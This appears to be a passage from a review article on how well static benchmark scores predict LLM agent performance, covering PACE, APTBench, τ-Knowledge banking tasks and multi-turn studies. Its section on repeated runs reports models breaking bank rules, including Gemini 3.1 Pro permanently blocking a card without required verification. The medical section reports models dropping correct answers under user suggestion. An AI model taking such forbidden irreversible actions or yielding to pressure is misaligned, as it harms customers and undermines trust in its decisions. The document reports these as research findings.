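SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error, 2.1 points, and the weakest rank correlation, 0.67. Errors can be small because the models' scores are close together. Lasso's predictions for this benchmark had a mean error of only 2.8 points, even though their rank correlation with the real scores was 0.15. For someone choosing a coding agent, the correlation is more informative than the error. With 14 models, the approximate 95% interval around the 0.67 correlation runs from 0.22 to 0.89.

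Song and colleagues also tried sets of 25 to 500 questions. The average rank correlation was 0.83 with 25 questions, 0.79 with 50, 0.81 with 100 and 0.87 with 400. More questions seem to help, but differences of a few hundredths are probably noise.

The method is cheap only after the questions have been chosen. Choosing them required full agentic results for all 14 models and running each model on the whole pool of questions, which costs several hundred dollars per model at Claude Sonnet 4.5's prices. Song and colleagues expect to repeat the selection periodically, since predictions may fail for models unlike the original 14. They also warn that a developer who knows the chosen questions could train a model to answer them without making it a better agent.

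### Which questions predicted agentic scores

The next table shows where some of the 100 questions for each target came from. The limits for GPQA and MMLU are the number of questions left after subtracting those from other benchmarks.

| Source benchmark | What it tests | GAIA | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multimodal | SWT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench | Planning a series of actions | 37 | 7 | 22 | 56 |
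| VisualWebBench | Understanding web pages from images | 6 | 34 | 10 | 34 |
| VisualPuzzles | Visual reasoning | 14 | 29 | 6 | 5 |
| BFCL | Writing calls to software tools | 11 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| RepoBench-R | Finding relevant code in a project | 0 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| GPQA and MMLU together | Academic knowledge and reasoning | at most 3 | at most 7 | at most 2 | 0 |

IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions about the form of its answer, supplied another 26 questions for GAIA. GPQA and MMLU make up at least a third of the pool but supplied at most 12 of the 400 chosen questions. So PACE's success doesn't show that a high GPQA or MMLU score predicts a good agent. Song and colleagues compared PACE with other ways of choosing questions and with small random samples of the agentic tasks, but not with scores on whole benchmarks.

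Song and colleagues interpret the selected questions as showing which abilities each target benchmark requires. This is plausible for GAIA, because an agent that browses the web has to plan its steps and give its answer in the requested form. It is less clear why image questions should predict SWE-bench Verified, where the agent repairs code from a written description. Their explanation is that image questions separate the leading models sharply, while most of the 14 models can already handle the direct coding questions.

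Some of the 14 models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder, are text-only. Image questions may predict coding scores only because the models that accept images also happen to be the better coding agents, even though fixing the bugs requires no visual skill. Song and colleagues caution that with so few models, the weights on individual questions may be unreliable.

### Weak correlations for whole benchmarks

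Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *APTBench*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about ordinary benchmark scores. They asked whether developers can tell during pretraining that a model will make a good agent. Pretraining produces a base model, which usually can't carry out long tasks. Post-training then shapes how the model converses, follows instructions and uses tools.

Qin and colleagues gathered published results for twelve models. They compared the base versions' scores on MMLU and on mathematics and coding tests with the finished versions' scores on agentic benchmarks. These were SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench (a set of command-line tasks), and the retail and airline versions of τ²-bench. Most of the correlations were weak, and more than half were negative.

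Six of the models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, but their finished versions were as much as 30 points apart on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 scored above 92. Yet all three did about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. A few models, including GLM-4.5, did well on nearly all the agentic tests, which suggests that agentic skill carries over between kinds of tasks even when the older benchmarks don't predict it.

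Qin and colleagues then built short questions from agents' work. For some, they took records of successful attempts, showed a base model the steps so far, and had it choose the next step or write the next command. For others, the model had to locate a bug or pick the statements in a report that a given web page supported. Scores on these questions correlated strongly and positively with SWE-bench Verified scores, although the comparison left out several of the original models because their base versions weren't public.

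The new questions also fail to capture some models' abilities. GLM-4.5 is one of the better coding agents after post-training, but it averaged 40.3% on the software questions, behind the smaller GLM-4.5-Air at 41.9%. It scored zero on writing the next command in a bug fix.

### Long documents and long tasks

An agent's instructions, tool descriptions and earlier steps can add up to a very long text. *Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that handle long documents well also make better agents. It compares ten models' scores on three static tests of long-document understanding with their results on General AgentBench, the paper's collection of search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. It reports consistently weak correlations overall, with a moderate one between one of the static tests and the reasoning tasks, which require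 calculations from long documents and no tools.

Their method makes the relationship look weaker than it is. For every pair of models, they correlated the size of the gap on a static test with the size of the gap on the agentic tasks. This ignores which model was ahead. If one model leads by 20 points on the static test and trails by 20 on the agentic tasks, the calculation treats the results as agreeing. Even when two tests favour the same models, the method produces a low correlation. For scores that follow a bell curve, an ordinary correlation of 0.46 becomes about 0.19.

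The ordinary correlation, calculated from the averages that Li and colleagues publish, is 0.46. It rises to about 0.7 when each agent has only the tools meant for its task. With ten models, both figures are very uncertain, and 0.46 is compatible with no relationship. Still, neither figure supports the claim that static long-document tests barely correlate with agentic performance.

The difference between the two figures reflects a problem that static questions don't test. In the main version of General AgentBench, an agent sees the tools for every kind of task at once. On the τ²-bench tasks, about 40% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's tool calls went to tools meant for other kinds of task. Adding the extra tools cut GPT-5's average on tool-use tasks from 78.3% to 45.8%, while DeepSeek-V3.2's fell only from 61.8% to 60.1%, which put it ahead of GPT-5. A forecast of agentic performance can therefore be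 right about the model and still fail because the working environment changed.

### Why the studies disagree

PACE shows that static results contain enough information to predict agentic scores, provided one can choose and weight the questions. APTBench shows that the usual averages can lose that information, as in the invented example. Its own questions, designed to resemble agents' work, support the idea that the choice of questions matters more than whether the model answers them in a single step.

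PACE also has an advantage because Song and colleagues gave the short questions and the agentic tasks to the same finished models. Qin and colleagues ran the static tests on base models, then looked at agentic results after each developer had done its own post-training. Two models with equal MMLU scores at the end of pretraining may perform very differently as agents if only one developer trains heavily on tool use. For a buyer comparing finished models, static scores should track agentic performance somewhat more closely than Qin and colleagues found.

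Range restriction probably explains much of the rest. The six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU are so close that differences in how their developers ran the test could change their order. A correlation of about 0.7 across the whole field can shrink to about 0.2 among models with similar scores, and in a sample of twelve models, a true correlation of 0.2 comes out negative more than a quarter of the time. Because Qin and colleagues used largely the same models for every comparison, one unlucky sample could make many of the correlations negative at once. Their results are as consistent with a weak positive relationship as with none, and are poor evidence that knowledge makes a model a worse agent.

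PACE's 14 models are all recent and strong, so range restriction affects them too. PACE gets around this by dropping the questions that every model answers correctly and keeping those on which the models differ. Buyers can't do the same when a developer publishes only an MMLU average.

### The Remote Labor Index

Range restriction matters just as much for the newest models. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

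No model could lead by that much on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-6 Astra already scores 96.3%. The S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough idea of how small the difference in scores might be. If both tests had the same slope, an improvement that raised a model's score from 21% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index would raise its GPQA Diamond score from 96.3% to 98.6%. That is a difference of four or five questions, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

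Scores are further from 100% on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of knowledge across many academic disciplines. Anthropic reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 using tools. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher, but the questions and testers were different, so the six-point gap is only a rough guide. One model completed twice as many freelance projects as the other, a difference no one would have expected from these scores.

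Doubling the score on the Remote Labor Index doesn't make a model twice as useful for everything. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, judges Claude Fable 5.2 not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. This is one user's impression, but it fits the scores, since a demanding freelance project can expose differences that a routine request doesn't.

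A high rank also doesn't guarantee adequate work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of its capabilities index.

### Agents without a user

None of PACE's four target benchmarks includes a user the agent can talk to. A GAIA agent receives a question and then works alone with its tools. In the software benchmarks, the agent starts from a written bug report and can't ask the person who wrote it to clarify. Song and colleagues list eleven abilities that their benchmarks cover, including planning, tool use and recovering from errors, but not asking for missing information or explaining a result to someone who has misunderstood it. Their predictions are therefore evidence about agents that work alone. Testing whether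 static scores also predict how well a model deals with people requires a different kind of benchmark, such as one in which models serve simulated bank customers.

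## Fifteen models as bank customer service agents

In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well benchmark scores predicted the success of 15 models as customer service agents for a fictional bank. Predictions based on the scores were only modestly better than guessing the average for every model. The scores predicted that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro would do best, but it came second to last.

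### The banking tasks

Barres and colleagues set out the format in *τ²-Bench* (2025). The model under test acts as an agent serving a simulated customer. At each turn, it either writes to the customer or uses a tool, such as one that reads or changes the company's records. In the original retail, airline and telecom versions, the agent's instructions contain the company's policy.

Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, added a banking setting in which agents have to find the policy themselves. They search 698 documents about accounts, cards and internal procedures. Some of the documents describe tools, 51 in all, that the agent can learn about only by finding those documents. The 97 tasks each require, on average, 19 documents and between nine and ten tool calls.

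In one task, the customer wants to dispute a payment and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the order matters, but many agents follow the customer's order. In another, the customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus without naming a type of account. Many agents assume the customer means credit cards and don't ask.

The simulated customer follows hidden rules about what to reveal and when. For example, the customer may wait until the agent has frozen three debit cards before mentioning that one has turned up in a jacket pocket.

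When the conversation ends, a program compares the bank's records with the correct final state. *τ³-Bench*, an announcement by the benchmark's developer, Sierra, states that even a polished conversation scores zero if the records are wrong. According to *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the tasks, the agent must also have told the customer every required fact, and a conversation that breaks off early scores zero.

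The tasks are hard. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of them. Even when given exactly the documents it needed, the best model completed only 39.7%. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now lists Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%. A model that completes a task once may also fail it on the next attempt. In one set-up, GPT-5.2 completed 24.7% of the tasks on an average attempt, but only 13.4% on all four attempts.

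Reasoning ability probably matters for these tasks. GPT-5.2 completed 25.5% of them at its high reasoning setting and 11.6% with reasoning switched off, using the same documents and search method both times.

### Seven benchmark scores and seven operations

Guo and colleagues summarised each model's general abilities with seven benchmark scores. The table shows how far apart the 15 models scored on each benchmark.

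| Ability | Test | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the task | MultiChallenge (conversations of several turns) | 26.8–75.3 |
| Selecting information | MRCR (finding passages in very long texts) | 39.2–97.7 |
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 84.2–91.6 |
| Combining information | LongBench v2 (questions on long documents) | 43.7–74.4 |
| Reasoning | Average of GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam | 63.0–74.0 |
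| Self-monitoring | Whether the model is more confident when its answers are right | 65.3–86.2 |
| Constrained expression | IFBench (exact instructions about the answer) | 63.4–83.0 |

They then scored how each model worked, using 1,451 transcripts of banking conversations, 96 or 97 for each model. They divided the work into seven operations:

- goal interpretation: keeping to what the customer wants and the limits on it
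- state tracking: taking in new information and using it correctly
- planning: putting the steps in a workable order
- action selection: choosing a suitable and permitted action, with the right details
- progress monitoring: knowing what is done, pending, failed or blocked
- recovery: correcting an earlier mistake
- termination: continuing, stopping or handing over at the right point

For each operation, a transcript gets 0 for failure, 0.5 for partial success and 1 for full success. A transcript gets no recovery score if the agent made no mistakes. Guo and colleagues averaged the results and put them on a scale from 0 to 100. A model's overall operation score is the average across operations and transcripts.

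An automatic pipeline did this marking, with the models' names and rewards hidden. It first listed what each task required, then judged the transcript against the list. An AI assistant settled the 12 transcripts that the pipeline didn't accept automatically. Any systematic preference in the marking model, such as for one developer's style of working, would also affect the operation scores.

The simulated customer is another weak point. Shi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to play the customer, and human annotators found serious errors by the customer in only 4 of 194 conversations. Guo and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Pro, so that check doesn't cover their runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro was also one of the 15 models they tested. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers lack much of what makes real ones difficult, such as varying expertise, colloquial language and unclear writing.

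### Predicting the success of an unseen family

Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so one Claude model's result may give away another's. Guo and colleagues therefore held out a whole family at a time. To predict the three Claude models, for example, they fitted the predictor to the other 12 models. The prediction has the form

ŷ = b + β · z

where z holds the model's seven benchmark scores, β holds a weight for each score and b is a constant. Seven weights are a lot to estimate from 12 to 14 models, so they used ridge regression, which chooses b and β to minimise

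Σ(y − ŷ)² + α‖β‖²

The second term penalises large weights, and α, which they set at 10, controls how strongly. They measured success partly with

Q² = 1 − Σ(t − t̂)² / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is a model's actual result, t̂ the prediction and t̄ the average result of the models used for fitting. Perfect predictions give 1, guessing the average gives 0, and anything worse than that gives a negative number. Suppose two models score 40 and 60 and the average of the other models is 50. Guessing 50 for both gives squared errors that add up to 200. Predicting 45 and 55 reduces the total to 50, so Q² is 0.75.

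The next table shows how well Guo and colleagues predicted each model's average task reward, which runs from 0 to 100.

| Prediction based on | Rank correlation | Mean error (points) | Q² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other families | – | 8.5 | 0 |
| Seven benchmark scores | 0.42 | 6.9 | 0.38 |
| Seven operation scores | 0.69 | 4.8 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.78 | 4.6 | 0.73 |

The bell-curve formula used earlier for pairs of models converts a correlation of 0.42 to about a 64% chance of picking the better of two models, and 0.78 to about 78%. With only 15 models, the approximate 95% interval around 0.42 runs from −0.12 to 0.77, so the benchmark scores could be anything from useless to very informative.

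Holding out families also biases the correlation downwards. Leaving out a strong family lowers the average of the remaining models, so its forecast starts from a lower base than a weak family's. For the overall operation score, that base is 62.6 for the Claude models, the strongest family, and 65.3 for MiniMax M3, the weakest model. The true relationship between benchmark scores and banking success is therefore probably somewhat stronger than the correlation of 0.42 suggests.

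### How much rests on one model

Of all the operations, the benchmark scores were best at predicting action selection (Q² of 0.44) and planning (0.41), and worst at predicting recovery (0.18) and termination (0.15). This may be because exam-style tests reveal more about choosing and ordering steps than about catching a mistake or stopping at the right time.

But the rank correlations between predicted and actual scores were only 0.10 to 0.32 for the seven operations. For the overall operation score, the correlation was 0.17 even though Q² was 0.37.

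Most of the discrepancy comes from MiniMax M3, which had by far the lowest scores on MultiChallenge and MRCR and was the worst agent. Because Q² is based on squared errors, correctly predicting one extreme result can raise it a lot. Leaving MiniMax M3 out of the final calculation lowers Q² from 0.37 to about 0.13, while leaving out Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model with the largest prediction error, raises it to about 0.56.

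Little of the warning about MiniMax M3 came from MMLU-Pro or the reasoning tests. Its reasoning score of 65.0 was close to those of several much better agents. Its MMLU-Pro score was the lowest of the 15, but by less than two points.

In the individual scores that Guo and colleagues publish for the 15 models, the overall operation score has a rank correlation of about 0.32 with MMLU-Pro and 0.41 with the reasoning score. Neither correlation is clearly different from zero in such a small sample. The MMLU-Pro scores also all lie within 7.4 points of one another, and such a narrow range would weaken their correlation with the operation score even if knowledge mattered a great deal.

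The choice of α also affects the results. Guo and colleagues chose 10 after trying several values on all 15 models, so the predictor was tuned slightly to the models it was supposed to predict. They also ran a stricter version that chose α using only the models in the fitting set. The error for the task reward rose from 6.9 to 7.8 points, not much better than the 8.5 from guessing the average. For the overall operation score, the error rose from 4.5 to 8.0 points, worse than the 5.9 from guessing the average.

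Scores on one benchmark, IFBench, correlated negatively with all seven operations, most strongly with recovery, at −0.75. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 had the two lowest IFBench scores and the two highest recovery scores. Without the Claude models, the correlation weakens to −0.42, which is compatible with no relationship among the remaining 12. Guo and colleagues examined 49 such correlations, so a few would look large by chance. The result is therefore weak evidence that following exact instructions makes an agent worse at correcting its mistakes.

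### Why the operation scores predict better

The operation scores have an unfair advantage over the benchmark scores because they come from the same conversations as the rewards. If a model was lucky in those conversations, its reward and operation scores both went up, while its benchmark scores stayed the same. Each model attempted each task about once, so by the formula given earlier, a success rate of 40% on 97 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points. Even a perfect measure of ability would therefore miss the rewards by several points, so some of the 6.9-point error reflects luck in the banking runs.

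The scoring may also have made the two measures agree more closely. The pipeline's input didn't include the reward, but it did include how each conversation ended and what Guo and colleagues call "outcome anchors". A fairer test would use the operation scores from half of the tasks to predict the rewards on the other half.

Adding the benchmark scores to the operation scores helps very little. It reduces the error from 4.8 to 4.6 points in the main analysis but raises it from 4.8 to 6.1 in the stricter version. Someone who has already watched a model handle a representative set of requests would learn little more from its benchmark scores.

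A good operation score doesn't necessarily cause success, either, because an agent that gets past one mistake still has many opportunities to make another. Guo and colleagues returned three models to saved points in 38 conversations, corrupted a correct step or repaired a faulty one, and let the models continue. The average reward didn't change in 12 of the 17 groups of cases. Repairing a tool's name led to success once, but not when they repeated the experiment.

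### Gemini 3.1 Pro and two models with lower scores

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third of the 15 models on MMLU-Pro and fourth on reasoning. The table compares it with Gemini 3.6 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.6 Flash | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 91.0 | 89.3 | 86.7 |
| GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam | 70.6 | 66.8 | 65.9 |
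| Predicted operation score | 68.5 | 66.3 | 63.4 |
| Actual operation score | 54.8 | 65.8 | 68.5 |
| Difference | −13.7 | −0.5 | +5.1 |

GLM-5.2 scored lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro on all seven parts of the benchmark profile and higher on all seven operations. Any weighting of the seven benchmark scores would therefore have ranked these two models in the wrong order, unless it gave at least one benchmark a negative weight. Gemini 3.6 Flash also did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on every operation, but its benchmark profile was more mixed, with slightly higher scores than Gemini 3.1 Pro on MultiChallenge, MRCR and IFBench.

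Gemini 3.6 Flash is both lighter and five months newer than the other Gemini model, so comparing the two doesn't show that a lighter model makes a better agent. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) dates its release to July 2026. Google seems to have improved its models' agentic work between the two releases. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) described such work as a historical weakness of Gemini models and reported a large advance with Gemini 3.5 Flash. On GDPval-AA, a set of professional tasks scored with chess-style ratings, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1656, compared with 1314 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

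The difference in age may not be the whole explanation. Shi and colleagues had tested the previous generation on the same banking tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemini 3 Pro in all five set-ups. Flash scored 20.6% and Pro scored 15.7% when the agents searched the documents through a command line.

Shi and colleagues' results suggest that Gemini 3 Pro could apply the bank's rules about as well as GPT-5.2 but was much worse at finding them. When the agents received the right documents at the start, Gemini 3 Pro completed 33.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 completed 32.7%. When both had to search with the same tool, Gemini 3 Pro completed only 12.9%, compared with 24.7% for GPT-5.2. Google built Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model may have the same weakness.

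That would explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro does well in other customer service tests, where the agent starts with the company's policy. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model's official description, reports success rates of 90.8% on τ²-Bench's retail tasks and 99.3% on its telecom tasks, almost the same as for Claude Opus 4.6. Princeton's *Provider* page reports 82.1% on a cleaned-up set of airline tasks, about level with Gemini 3.5 Flash's 80.8%.

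Gemini 3.1 Pro also does worse than expected outside banking. On ITBench-AA, in which agents diagnose faults in computer systems, it scored 30%, while Gemma 4 31B, a small Google model, scored 37%, according to a post on Hugging Face. Guo and colleagues studied only banking, and a forecast that is 14 points too high there could be about right for a shop whose policy fits into the agent's instructions.

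All three Claude models, by contrast, did 5.5 to 8.0 points better than their benchmark scores predicted. This fits Epoch AI's earlier finding that Claude models tend to exceed their general level on agentic tasks.

### Repeated runs from the same starting point

Guo and colleagues tested whether models' departures from their forecasts were an accident of the particular tasks by splitting 93 of the tasks into two groups and repeating the whole analysis on each. The models that beat or fell short of their forecasts in one group mostly did the same in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Across 20 other splits, the median correlation was 0.76. A bank that tried several models on some of its own requests could therefore expect to learn something about how they would handle the rest.

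Recovery was an exception. Its correlation with the benchmark scores was 0.01 in the main split, possibly because recovery scores are based on fewer conversations than the other scores and depend on which mistakes came up.

Models can also differ because their conversations diverge early. Guo and colleagues removed this source of variation by returning Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 to identical points in saved conversations from 18 tasks. Each model had the same conversation history, bank records and tools, and continued several times for up to three steps.

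Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the bank's rules at least once in 6 of the 18 tasks, GLM-5.2 in 3 and Claude Fable 5 in 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated its violation under the same conditions in 4 tasks, GLM-5.2 in 2 and Claude Fable 5 in 1. With so few tasks, the difference between 6 and 1 could be due to chance. The tasks also included cases that Guo and colleagues had inspected beforehand, so the counts don't measure how often each model breaks the rules in general.

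In one case, a customer reported a stolen card. Gemini 3.1 Pro permanently blocked the card without the required verification in all three repetitions. It did the same in all three repetitions when Guo and colleagues added an instruction to identify the customer's goal, the applicable rules and any missing evidence before acting. GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 didn't break the rule, but they hadn't yet protected the card after their first step.

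In another case, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the cash withdrawal limit on an account that qualified, then raised it on one that didn't. A test that graded only the first step would have marked the response correct.

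## Tasks whose information arrives over several turns

A bank's customer service agent has to search documents, use tools and follow rules as well as hold a conversation, so its failures don't show how much the conversation itself matters. Researchers can isolate the conversation's effect by keeping a task the same and changing only how its information reaches the model. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) did this by splitting ordinary instructions into pieces and revealing at most one per turn. Scores fell by 39% on average across 15 models, but their ranking changed little.

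### Instructions revealed piece by piece

Laban and colleagues took 600 instructions from existing static benchmarks and split each one across several messages. In one of the originals, the model has to work out how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add the hourly rate, the target of 60 and the melting. A model that answers as soon as it knows the rate and the target will say three hours, but the right answer is five because eight snowballs melt every hour.

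GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and selected which piece to reveal next. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. When the tested models received all the pieces at once as a bulleted list, they kept 95% of their original scores, so the rewording explains little of the drop in scores.

The table gives results for six of the models, averaged over the five tasks that all 15 attempted. The last two columns cover one of those tasks, writing calls to software tools.

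| Model | Five tasks, complete | Five tasks, in pieces | Tool calls, complete | Tool calls, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5 | 51.7 | 97.8 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.1 | 56.2 | 94.7 | 62.9 |
| GPT-4o | 82.8 | 51.4 | 96.1 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.8 | 48.4 | 95.0 | 71.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63.4 | 37.0 | 83.5 | 55.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4 | 28.8 | 82.9 | 45.5 |

Across all 15 models, the five-task averages for complete and split instructions have a rank correlation of 0.90. Scores on complete instructions therefore predicted the order of the models well, but every model succeeded less often when the instructions were split. On tool calls alone, the correlation is only 0.54. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked third with complete instructions and twelfth with split ones, behind the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Both correlations compare results on the same tasks, so a benchmark made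 up of different tasks would probably be a weaker predictor.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times. A model's near-best result (the 90th percentile) fell by 16% on average, but the gap between its near-best and near-worst results more than doubled, to about 50 points. They found that models often guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and keep building on it after new facts have made it wrong.

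An extra experiment supports this explanation. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% with instructions split across turns, and 76.6% when the user also restated every piece at the end. It scored 90.9% when it received the same list with no conversation before it, so the earlier exchanges lowered its score by about 14 points even when it had all the information.

Few people reveal exactly one fact per message, as the simulated user did, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also became much less reliable when the instruction came in just two pieces. The simulated user was helpful in that it always supplied every fact eventually, whereas a real patient may never mention an important symptom.

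The newest models in the experiment date from spring 2025, and later work suggests that the problem persists, though in a different form. *TurnWise* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Chat still does worse over several turns than in a single turn. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, GPT-5.5 was best at remembering constraints, Grok 4.5 at combining information, and Claude Opus 4.6 at holding back from actions it shouldn't take. Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at remembering constraints but weak at tracking changes. For example, after a user revised a price several times, it reported an old value.

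### GPQA questions after an earlier conversation

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025) tested six models on GPQA Diamond, giving them each question in full after up to 64,000 tokens (roughly 48,000 words) of unrelated conversation.

In one version, the earlier text was real chats between people and other chatbots. In another, it was solved MMLU questions from non-science subjects such as law and history. For that version, the team either gave the instructions on how to answer only at the start or repeated them just before the GPQA question. The table shows accuracy with the longest earlier text.

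| Model | No earlier text | After chats | After MMLU questions, instructions at start | After MMLU questions, instructions repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 54.5% | 48.1% | 46.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 45.8% | 35.5% | 51.0% |
| Gemini Flash | 47.6% | 42.1% | 12.8% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.1% | 39.2% | 20.5% | 41.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 41.2% | 38.4% | 19.0% | 36.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 36.5% | 35.2% | 31.5% | 34.5% |

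Hankache and colleagues conclude that a single-turn test such as GPQA is an inadequate guide to performance over several turns, and their results support this for absolute accuracy. But the ranking of the six models did not change after the chats, or after the MMLU questions when the team repeated the instructions. After the chats, larger models lost at least as much accuracy as smaller models in the same family, but did not score below them.

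The models' ranking changed only when the instructions were far away. Claude Haiku rose from last to third, and Gemini Flash fell from third to last. Three models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that something other than scientific reasoning had failed. The team read the answers and found that the main problem was formatting, as models often wrote answers in a form the marking script couldn't read. That would matter in software that passes answers to another program, but a person reading the reply might not notice.

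Recent models seem to handle long histories better. *MIRAGE* (2026), a test in which assistants must use evidence from earlier in a conversation, reports that GPT-5 kept 94% of its correct answers after a long history was added. Smaller open models degraded much more.

### Answer options in sequence

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and 15 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models received all the facts of a medical case at the start but saw the possible answers gradually. The questions came from MedQA (US licensing exams), MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) and a collection of difficult real cases published in JAMA journals.

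Suppose a man's big toe has become hot, swollen and very painful overnight, and fluid from the joint contains the needle-shaped crystals typical of gout. The options are gout, an infected joint, pseudogout and rheumatoid arthritis. Given all four at once, a model picks gout. In the sequential version, it first chooses between gout and infection, and again picks gout. The user then suggests pseudogout and asks whether the model will keep its answer or switch, and it keeps gout. When the user suggests rheumatoid arthritis in the same way, the model switches. It has abandoned the right answer without receiving any new information about the toe, so the question counts as a failure.

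Small weaknesses compound in this design. A model that keeps the right answer 95% of the time at each of three decisions keeps it through all three 86% of the time (0.95³). At 80% per decision, that falls to 51%.

The team also removed the right answer and made "none of the above" the correct choice, so the model had to keep abstaining as wrong diagnoses arrived. In a third test, after the model correctly abstained, the user suggested either another wrong diagnosis or the right one. The table shows some results on the JAMA cases.

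| Model | Accuracy, options together | Accuracy, options in sequence | Kept abstaining | Switched to a wrong suggestion | Switched to the right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 76.2% | 49.0% | 20.1% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 52.5% | 19.2% | 53.0% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.2% | 37.8% | 25.8% | 59.7% | 93.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3% | 40.9% | 38.2% | 21.6% | 51.7% |
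| Qwen 3 32B | 60.7% | 12.8% | 12.8% | 47.2% | 47.2% |

The larger Llama model accepted suggestions more readily than the smaller one, whether they were right or wrong. It recognised the correct diagnosis far more often, but also switched from a correct abstention to a wrong diagnosis nearly three times as often. The smaller model maintained abstentions better on all three question sets, but on MedQA and MedMCQA the larger one ended with more correct answers when a correct answer was available.

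Guo, Yan and colleagues report an average fall of up to 30% in accuracy and abstention, and 65% in some models. The accuracy figures depend heavily on three Qwen 3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. These three finished with about 6% accuracy on MedQA and 13% on the other two sets, almost exactly what they would get by choosing at random between two options at each of four and three decisions, respectively. They also switched to right and wrong suggestions about equally often, which looks more like a failure to handle the question of whether to keep or change an answer than a medical judgement. Depending on the question set, average accuracy fell by 14 to 17 points across all 17 models, but by only 7 to 10 points when those three are excluded.

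The published table compares each model's final abstention rate with a starting rate, but the starting rates are identical to the accuracy scores from the first experiment. The average falls of 32 to 37 points therefore don't measure how much the conversation reduced abstention. The final rates are still worrying. Even GPT-5.2, which lost at most 2.5 points of accuracy, maintained a correct abstention in only 49% to 70% of cases.

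Across the 17 models, ordinary MedQA accuracy has a rank correlation of about 0.4 with accuracy when the information arrives in sequence. Excluding the three Qwen models raises the correlation to about 0.75. Guo, Yan and colleagues had the models answer without first reasoning in writing, so the results may exaggerate the weakness of models that normally do.

### Tasks in which the model has to ask

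*Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a model only the rules of a game and makes it ask for all other information, rather than supplying that information gradually. In the simplest example, the program hides a number from 1 to 4. The model can ask whether the number is odd, whether it is above 2, or whether it is one particular number. The first two questions are enough to identify any of the four numbers. The benchmark has 474 games, each at five levels of difficulty.

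Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 74.2% of the tasks, Claude 4.5 73.6% and GPT-5.4 49.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and lighter model, solved 65.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had ranked second to last of 15 models as a bank agent, so doing well in one interactive setting doesn't guarantee doing well in another.

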